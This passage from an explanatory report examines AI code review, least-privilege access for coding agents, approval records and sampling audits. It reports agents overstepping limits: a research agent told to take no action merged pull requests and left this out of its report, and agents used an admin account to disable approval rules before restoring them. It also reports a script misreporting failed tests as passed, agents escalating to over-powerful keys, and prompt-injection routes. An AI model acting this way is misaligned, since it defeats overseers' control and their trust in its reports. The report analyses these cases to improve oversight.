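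The average review cost $1.19, and reviews of trivial changes cost 20 cents. At 20 cents each, reviewing the 2,600 papercut fixes a day in the earlier illustration for Anthropic would cost $520 a day, while having people review them would take 430 hours. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to leave a papercut fix unreviewed. But Cloudflare says its system doesn't replace human review, partly because it can't check whether a change will break other systems that depend on the code.

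Intercom's automated reviewer approves more than 19% of the pull requests in the company's two main codebases without a person. In a pilot of just over 100 changes, Intercom didn't have to reverse any that the reviewer had approved. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because Intercom reverses only about 0.5% of AI-written changes to its backend (server) code. At that rate, that many changes would have a 59% chance of producing no reversals even if the reviewer contributed nothing.

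Intercom also reports reversing about 5.4% of human-written backend changes, roughly ten times the rate for AI-written changes. But these figures compare human and AI authors, and people may have written the harder changes. The reversal rates also reflect only problems that someone noticed.

Meta built RADAR because it was getting 51% more code changes per engineer than a year earlier, mostly because of agents, and colleagues were reviewing a falling share of them within a day. RADAR first estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident in a live system. If the risk is low enough, an AI reviewer reads the code and must be able to place every part of it in a safe category, such as tidying or removing unused code. Some recurring AI jobs also need a clean record over the previous 60 days, and their changes wait for a set time before merging so that a person can reject them.

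RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes by the time of the study. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Much of this gap could come from selecting safe changes before review. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, whatever review they received. The same score would leave 40% of the harmful changes among those it did not flag.

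GitHub has made approval by AI available far beyond these companies. In September, it announced that an approval from Copilot, its AI assistant, could count towards the number a repository requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. Days earlier, GitHub (2026) had added an option for Copilot to automatically review pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. With both options on, it seems Copilot could write a change and also supply the required approval.

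### The case for replacing human review

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, goes much further in *The End of Code Review*. He argues that agents should review nearly all code, and that people should step in only when an agent is unsure or a change is high-risk.

His argument is strongest when machine review is compared with what human reviewers actually do. Agents can write hundreds of lines of tidy, plausible code with errors that show only when someone runs it or traces data through the whole program. A person with a queue of such changes tends to approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. This review slows the team down and makes the code seem safer than it is. A reviewing agent can read the full files, the tests and the history of the code, then try out a fix. As agents improve, they miss fewer defects that a person would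 catch, but the person's time costs as much as before.

The older experiments support his doubts about human reviewers. In one by Braz and colleagues, most reviewers missed security flaws when nobody had asked them to look for any. The argument for AI review is even stronger for low-priority work, where the usual alternative is a quick glance or nothing, because an AI reviewer that misses half of all flaws is still better than no review.

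Monperrus offers no new experiments. Much of his evidence concerns how well agents fix bugs that someone has already reported, which is a different task from noticing them. He accepts that agents can approve a defect without expressing doubt, that text hidden in the code can manipulate them, and that a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. His main remedy for missed defects is to require several independent agents, perhaps using different models, to agree.

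He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. His proposal still depends on someone or something recognising which changes are high-risk.

### Do AI reviewers miss the same mistakes?

When Anthropic released its reviewer, one user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* objected that Claude would be reviewing code it had written. This arrangement is common. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests with an AI review. In 84% of them, the product that wrote the change also reviewed it. The study did not measure what those reviews missed, but several experiments in 2026 tested whether a different model would catch more.

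*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how many of 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 could be found by AI reviewers. A new session of the same model found 56, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, while two Claude sessions together found 64.

Adding a second model helped, but the two models tended to miss the same errors. Sixty-five errors got past both. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 96 errors between them. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from mixing models. The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because all the material was in Korean and Song relied on software to match findings to errors.

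Having a different model review code can make the code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then had each model review the solutions and correct them where necessary. The models could not run the code during review.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Fixed | Broken | Correct after review |
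|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |

When Claude reviewed its own solutions, it fixed three of the ten wrong ones and broke three correct ones. GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions and also fixed three, but broke 13 correct ones. In this experiment, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the solutions. A reviewer that only comments, or that can run tests, would probably break fewer correct solutions.

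Adding more reviewers doesn't reliably solve the problem either, which weakens the case for Monperrus's main remedy. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 code samples, and no model found anything in 19 of them. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), the best combination of reviewers chosen in advance only matched the strongest single reviewer.

Other results are more encouraging. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test of 12 current models on hardware designs, in which 11 missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. But the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and engineers may start to ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

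*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes an engineer who ran four commercial review tools on 146 real pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that the tools flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. This result covers only what the tools commented on and can't show which real bugs all four missed, so it is compatible with the evidence of shared blind spots.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI reviewers need an independent statement of what the code should do. Without one, the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it can make the same wrong assumption. A payment system may well have a detailed specification, but a fix for a minor annoyance usually has a one-line request at most. If an agent found the problem and started the work itself, no person may have written down what the fix should achieve.

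Some of practitioners' objections would apply even to an automated reviewer that found every bug. Osmani argues that a person must answer for the result and judge whether the change was worth making. Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners disagree about whether automated review makes code better and safer. Some also worry that teams will lose the understanding they gain from reading each other's changes. That loss matters most for a tool that someone may have to repair during an outage.

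### Two changes ranked by reach

Suppose a team has two changes waiting for review. One is a new 900-line dashboard that displays public data, holds no passwords and runs separately from the company's other systems. The other is a six-line papercut fix that stops a deployment script from printing a needless warning. That script holds the keys for installing software on all the company's servers.

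| Ranked by | Dashboard | Script fix | Which gets more review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 900 lines | 6 lines | Dashboard |
| Priority | Several teams have asked for it | Minor annoyance | Dashboard |
| Reach | Public data | Every server | Script fix |

The simplified code that Cloudflare published would give the dashboard a full review because the dashboard has more than 100 lines. It would classify the script fix as trivial and send it to one general reviewer instead of the full set of specialists, unless the file path looked security-related.

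A longer change has more room for mistakes. If mistakes are equally common per line, the 900-line dashboard has 150 times as many as the 6-line fix to the deployment script. The fix still has the greater expected harm if a mistake in it would do more than 150 times as much damage. That is quite possible, because a faulty deployment script could take down every server, whereas a wrong chart might waste an hour of someone's time.

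But the dashboard also takes about 150 times as long to read as the six-line fix to the script. At Panko's recommended pace of 100 lines an hour, the dashboard would take nine hours and the fix less than four minutes. The script's owner would need longer to check how the fix affects the rest of the script, but far less than nine hours. Each minute of review therefore prevents more harm if the team spends it on the script, as long as a mistake there would do more damage than one in the dashboard.

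A sensible team would have the owner review the fix, but could leave the dashboard to an AI reviewer and automated checks once someone had confirmed that its data was public and it held no keys. Osmani recommends much the same approach, which he calls grading review by "blast radius".

### Working out reach automatically

A company that merges thousands of changes a day would need software to sort them by risk. For each change, the software could find every program and workflow that uses the altered file, then list the accounts and keys available to each one. It could look up what those keys allow in the systems that issued them. It would also need to check which other programs install or run the results, and whether the change adds new access. The most harmful action these checks found possible would determine the change's risk grade.

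Much of this information already exists. Workflow files usually name the secrets they use, cloud services keep records of permissions, and many projects list their dependencies. But several of the earlier failures show how such a system could go wrong:

- **Misleading purposes.** Someone at PocketOS created a key to manage web addresses, but it could also delete the database. The software would have to check what a key can do and ignore what it is supposed to be for.
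- **Indirect routes.** Cline's agent could not change code, but it shared temporary storage with a workflow that held the publishing keys. A list of the agent's own permissions would have made it look safe.
- **Reach that grows later.** Microsoft's old signing key gained access to business email because other software changed. A grade from the previous year would have been wrong.
- **Influence through people.** JPMorgan's risk spreadsheet needed no special access to do harm, because the bank used its results to decide how much risk traders could take.

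Meta's method of predicting incidents doesn't require tracing every permission, but it has few past incidents to learn from when tools are little used or disasters are rare. Its safe categories include the removal of unused code, and Debian's disastrous change in 2006 could easily have looked like that.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a system which sorts changes by risk could send a dangerous one past the careful reviewers, and suggests a separate check on the sorting. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 changes have a wide reach. Software that recognises 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others would send people 680 changes to read instead of 10,000, but ten changes with a wide reach would still go through with only an AI review.

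Treating every unclear case as high-risk would catch more of those ten. But if the software marked many changes as unclear, people would soon be reading most changes again. A company can make the sorting easier by giving small tools less access, because a tool with no keys and no shared storage is much simpler to grade.

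## Limits on access, records of decisions and sampling, 2026

A team can also reduce the risk from low-priority work without reading more of it. It can limit what agents and their tools can access, record who accepted each change, shut down tools nobody needs, and check a random sample of the rest. Limits on access are especially useful because they still work when every reviewer, human or machine, has missed a mistake.

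### Access for agents

Few organisations achieve least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more access than they needed. Unlike missing access, which stops the work at once, excess access causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

They give the example of a programmer who asks a coding agent to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The job needs two read-only tools. But if the programmer connects the agent with an older type of access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and they work in every repository the programmer can use. A prompt injection in one of the issues could then make the agent publish private code. A token limited to reading that one repository would prevent this. But the programmer's next request might be to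 repair a program that won't build, which requires permission to change code, so it is easier to grant broad access once and leave it in place.

Asking a person to approve each extra permission is a weak safeguard. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of such requests. Most of the requests may have been reasonable, but someone who approves nearly everything can easily approve a dangerous request.

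Agents don't reliably choose a less powerful tool when it would be enough. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could do the job, three of them more powerful than necessary. Six of the models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks, while the best three did so in fewer than 10%.

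Agents were more likely to choose a powerful tool after temporary errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one of the best three models, chose one straight away in only five tasks, but in 35 tasks it chose one after two narrower tools had failed. The agent at PocketOS also used a more powerful key after an error. Newer models may be more careful, but a key with narrow permissions limits the damage whichever model uses it.

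### Four ways to limit access

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend that each agent have its own identity and keys, and that the keys expire when the job ends. The table adds two measures that suit small internal tools.

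| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account for each agent | Agents acting under a person's name with all of that person's access | More accounts to set up, limit and close |
| Keys that expire when the job ends | Later use of a stolen or forgotten key | A system for issuing keys, and jobs that fail if a key expires too soon |
| Copies of data in place of live data | Damage to live records | Storage, out-of-date figures and a second place from which data can leak |
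| Private hosting by default | Strangers finding an internal tool | An extra step for each outside user |

A separate account lets a company give an agent less access than its user has, though the company still has to set those limits. Amazon reportedly had not restricted Kiro in this way. A separate account also lets the company shut out a misbehaving agent without locking out its user.

Short-lived keys would have stopped the attack on Cline's users. Cline removed its vulnerable workflow eight days before someone used the stolen key, so a key that lasted an hour would have expired by then. Short-lived keys help less if the attacker still controls the agent and can steal each new one.

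Giving an agent copied data protects the live records only if the agent has no other way to reach them. PocketOS's agent was working in a test copy of the system when it found a key to the live one. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a group that publishes free security advice for programmers, recommends keeping keys to live systems out of the places where coding agents work. A copy of real customer records can also leak. A team can replace the names and account numbers with invented ones, but this takes work, and some faults appear only with real data.

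Private hosting by default would have protected the owners of exposed vibe-coded apps who had never thought about the visibility setting. It wouldn't have helped those who deliberately made an app public, or stopped a colleague with a login from seeing records they shouldn't.

### Access for each task

A separate account can still have far more access than any one job requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends setting an agent's permissions for its current task rather than for its lasting identity. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured the possible benefits and drawbacks of this approach using 600 invented tasks at an imaginary company. Noyan weighted the 15 possible permissions by risk, counting the riskiest three times as much as the least risky.

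Giving agents only the permissions that their department might need, instead of every permission, reduced weighted access by 27.9%. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it required raised the reduction to 84.4%. But the model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 of the 100 test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11, but it granted more unnecessary access. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should fail fewer than 10% of tasks in this way, and neither model achieved that.

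At a rate of 21%, missing permissions would stop about 550 of the 2,600 daily papercut fixes in the earlier illustration for Anthropic. That would be intolerable for urgent repairs, but a papercut fix can wait until someone has time to look at it. A mistaken refusal therefore does little harm, which makes low-priority work a good place to try strict limits.

These results come from one researcher's synthetic tasks. Noyan also warns that an attacker who can alter the task description can get the model to grant more access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such systems by their mistaken refusals, delays and burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop. It notes that the field has no agreed way to do this.

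### What narrow permissions can miss

Permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access or influence an agent that has it. Someone who checks permissions one at a time can miss both routes to the data, as well as indirect ones like the shared storage at Cline.

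Parkinson and colleagues describe a rule that no agent should have access to all three of these in one session: text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to change things or send information out. An agent that sorts bug reports has to read strangers' text and edit labels, so under this rule it should not have access to sensitive data in the same session.

They propose building the rule into a system of temporary permissions. An agent would start with little access and borrow more from a limited budget. Borrowing would cost more for powerful permissions and as the agent came closer to a forbidden combination:

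cost multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the forbidden combination already present)

The system would deduct 1.5 times the basic amount from the budget of an agent with one of the three elements, and three times the basic amount from the budget of an agent with two. It would refuse to grant the third. Unused permissions would keep using up the budget, which would give the agent a reason to return them. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested how well this works.

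An agent with the right permissions can still cause harm. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a news report about an AI assistant that, when asked to book gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, but booking a gym class would probably have seemed like one. They also suggest that organisations consider whether they could drop a low-value process instead of automating it.

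### What approvals recorded at Bashi AI

Separate accounts also affect what a company can learn from its records. Bashi AI is a London start-up whose software analyses confidential financial documents for lenders. In 2026 it was preparing for SOC 2, an independent audit of how a company protects customers' data. It planned to show the auditor that someone other than the author had approved each change.

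Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined whether a company's records could prove who had approved its code changes. Manji, the technical lead of its three-person engineering team, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through his own GitHub account. The agents wrote and reviewed code, submitted approvals and merged changes. They were involved in at least an estimated 84% of the 786 pull requests the company merged between July 21 and October 16.

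From October 3, GitHub's settings required a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's before any merge into the main branch, the shared version of the code. Excluding routine bot updates, 263 changes were merged under this rule, and all met it. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was submitted by an agent through Manji's account, and GitHub showed it as an ordinary approval by the technical lead. Of those 71 changes, 57 also showed signs of an agent's work.

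The 71 approvals don't prove that nobody looked at the changes. Manji made some of the decisions himself and asked an agent to submit them, and he left others to the agents. He didn't record which were which, so nobody can now tell them apart.

The other 192 changes had an engineer's approval, but agents often helped review those too. One of the two engineers said that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews before he or she checked their findings and made the decision. The same engineer approved two changes on condition that someone fix a problem first. GitHub counted these as full approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix.

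This also affects research on review. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung, 2026) examined 29,585 pull requests involving coding agents and found that, according to the records, a human almost always made the final decision to merge. Those records identify only the account used. If other teams let agents use people's accounts, such studies overstate how often a person decides, and the earlier figures on how much agent work people review may also be too high.

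### Instructions without a mechanism

Manji also found that written instructions did little to limit his agents. On August 19 he started a research agent and told it to report its findings and take no action. It merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The agent's report didn't mention this, and he learned of it from a routine check of the records.

The team turned corrections like this into standing rules for later agents to read. Of the 45 rules written between September 21 and October 8, three had a technical mechanism to enforce them, seven had a partial one, and 35 were only instructions. An account that could read code but not merge it would have stopped the research agent, however it interpreted its instructions.

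The agents could also turn off the approval rule, because Manji's account had administrator rights. On September 25 an agent suspended the rule for administrators, and agents merged nine changes before restoring it about two hours later. On September 29 a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting within ten seconds. From September 30 agents did this repeatedly as part of a recorded emergency repair. Anyone who inspected the settings between merges would have seen the rule in force.

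Agents' reports of their own work were sometimes wrong too. On October 1 a merging script recorded four changes as having passed their tests. Three had failed, and the test for the fourth had not started. The script had read a general status from GitHub instead of the result of the required test.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people change the approval rules. He would also require approval from a code owner and list only people as owners, so that agents could comment but their approvals wouldn't count. Anthropic gives customers much the same advice and also tells them to keep code owners' passwords and keys away from agents. Three days after the study period, Bashi AI had adopted little of this, and its agents were still using Manji's account.

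Requiring a person's approval for every minor fix would bring back the queue that agents were supposed to clear. A company could accept an agent's approval for software that can do little harm, as long as the approval appears under the agent's own name. The company would then know how many changes no person had approved and could check a sample of them.

The study covers one start-up and one repository, and the approval rule had been fully in force for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the paper with AI assistance. He also manages the two engineers he surveyed. He had saved transcripts only from his own machine, so he couldn't check whether agents had submitted the engineers' approvals. An AI model helped classify the 45 rules, and no second person checked the results. The approval counts are stronger evidence because they come from GitHub's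 records and matching commands in the transcripts.

Bashi AI's agents were mostly building the company's main product, and Manji did not sort the changes by priority. Still, a team that can't tell who approved changes to its product just before an audit is unlikely to know who approved a small internal tool.

### Registers, owners and shutdown dates

Most small tools are never audited, so a company first has to know that they exist. A register of agent-built tools could list what each one does, who is responsible for it, what it has access to and when it should shut down. An agent can fill in most of this as it builds the tool. But the scripts at Bashi AI show why a company should check these entries against independent records, such as the database's log of who used it.

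The six agencies recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't listed. This is stricter than the surveys and scans used to find shadow IT. A company could treat agent-built tools the same way, which would give people a practical reason to register them.

A register of tools limits access only to systems that check it. A script that uses an employee's own login would still run. If registering a tool takes weeks, or employees expect to be refused, they will probably use their own logins, just as bans on shadow IT led people to hide it.

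OWASP advises giving every AI-generated change a human owner who is responsible for its security and maintenance. Records of these owners soon go out of date as staff leave. If 15% leave each year, about 39% of tools will have lost their original owner after three years (1 − 0.85³). Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when the expert on an important system leaves, a new person should have about two months to learn it before work on the system has to stop. It may be simpler to turn off a minor tool if nobody volunteers to take it over.

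An automatic shutdown date shuts down a tool without anyone having to remember. Expiring keys can conveniently enforce the date, because the tool stops getting data when nobody renews its key. A cautious company could cut off access first and delete the tool a few months later, so a mistake is easy to reverse. Even then, a tool for preparing the annual accounts might look unused for eleven months and then fail when people need it.

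Agents have made shutdown dates more practical. If an agent can rebuild a dashboard in an afternoon, turning off the wrong one does much less harm than it used to, provided the company has kept the data.

There is little direct evidence that registers and shutdown dates prevent incidents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that the accounts it examined in several companies' cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, which suggests that many could be removed. But some unused permissions exist for emergencies, and the figure doesn't show how many incidents removing the rest would prevent. Official guidance is also unfinished. NIST's cyber security centre, the NCCoE, is still collecting comments for its project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

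### What a random sample can find

A company with thousands of small tools can check some of them at random. If p is the share of tools with a certain fault and n is the number of tools checked, then:

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is the formula used earlier for errors in spreadsheets.

| Share of tools with the fault | 20 tools checked | 100 tools checked | 1,000 tools checked |
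|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 33% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9.5% | 63% |

A sample of 100 tools will probably reveal a fault that 2% of them have, such as a password written into the code. It will probably miss a fault that only one tool in 1,000 has, and that tool could be able to delete the customer database.

The formula assumes that the person checking always notices the fault. If they notice it 60% of the time, the chance of finding, in 100 checks, a fault that affects 2% of tools falls from 87% to 70%. Checking fewer tools more thoroughly may therefore be better than checking many quickly.

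Even if a company checks a sample of 100 tools and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of all its tools are faulty. With 5,000 tools, that still allows for almost 150 faulty ones.

Sampling is unlikely to catch rare faults, and finding one doesn't remove the others. If ten of a company's 10,000 tools could cause a disaster, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including any of them, and if it includes one, the other nine will usually remain unchecked. Sampling is much more useful for common faults, because a company that finds the same mistake in several tools can search for it everywhere or change the settings that led to it.

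The same limit applies when people check software that sorts changes by risk. In the earlier example, the software sent 680 of 10,000 changes to people for review but left ten dangerous ones among the other 9,320. If people read 100 of those at random, they would have about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 2,400, several times as many as the software had sent them.

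It is better to check every tool known to have wide access and randomly sample the rest. This can still miss a tool that nobody knows is dangerous, so sampling can't replace limits on access.

### Asking people to explain what they accepted

Sampling can also test whether people understand the work they accept from agents. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that develop advanced AI. An independent auditor chooses a piece of research or software, studies it, and calls a meeting at short notice with the people responsible for it. Those people must explain what it does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer the auditor's questions.

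The people who directed the work and accepted the results are responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did. Each important part must have at least one person who can explain it, though nobody has to know everything. If nobody can explain a part, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until someone understands it. After repeated failures, a team can lose its permission to release anything. Individuals aren't supposed to be punished, since that would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

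These audits could test whether a person knows what they accepted, whereas Bashi AI's approvals recorded only that an account had accepted a change. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check agents' work more carefully if they might have to explain it. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more checking.

The same formula gives the number of audits needed. If people fail to explain 25% of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to explain 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. The method is meant to detect a general loss of understanding and is unlikely to find a single poorly understood script among thousands.

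The obvious objection is the time required. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the staff time needed to give the auditors access. About 52 hours per audit may be reasonable for understanding how a company trains its most powerful models, but it makes no sense for a one-line fix.

Auditors might also never examine low-priority work. They would mostly choose important or unusual work, and could drop a case before the meeting if the risk seemed low. Bodkin and colleagues want some audits to be random, and auditors could not drop those. But if a company randomly audited 22 of 2,000 pieces of work, each piece would have only about a 1% chance of being chosen.

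They define a piece of work by its purpose and effect, so one piece can include hundreds of pull requests or agent runs. This helps a little, because no auditor would spend 52 hours on one of the 800 fixes that Claude made at Anthropic, but the whole set could reasonably count as one piece of work.

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. If a pilot found no failures, either staff understood their work well or the questions were too easy, and the result wouldn't show which. Someone can also understand a program in general and still miss a dangerous flaw, as OpenSSL's reviewer did with Heartbleed.

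Bodkin and colleagues think a version for ordinary software would need less specialised auditors. For small internal tools, it could be as simple as asking the listed owner what the tool can access, who uses it and what would happen if it gave a wrong answer or stopped working. At 15 minutes per tool, a company could ask about 100 randomly chosen tools in 25 hours. If many owners didn't know what their tools could access, the company would have good reason to check the permissions of all its other tools.
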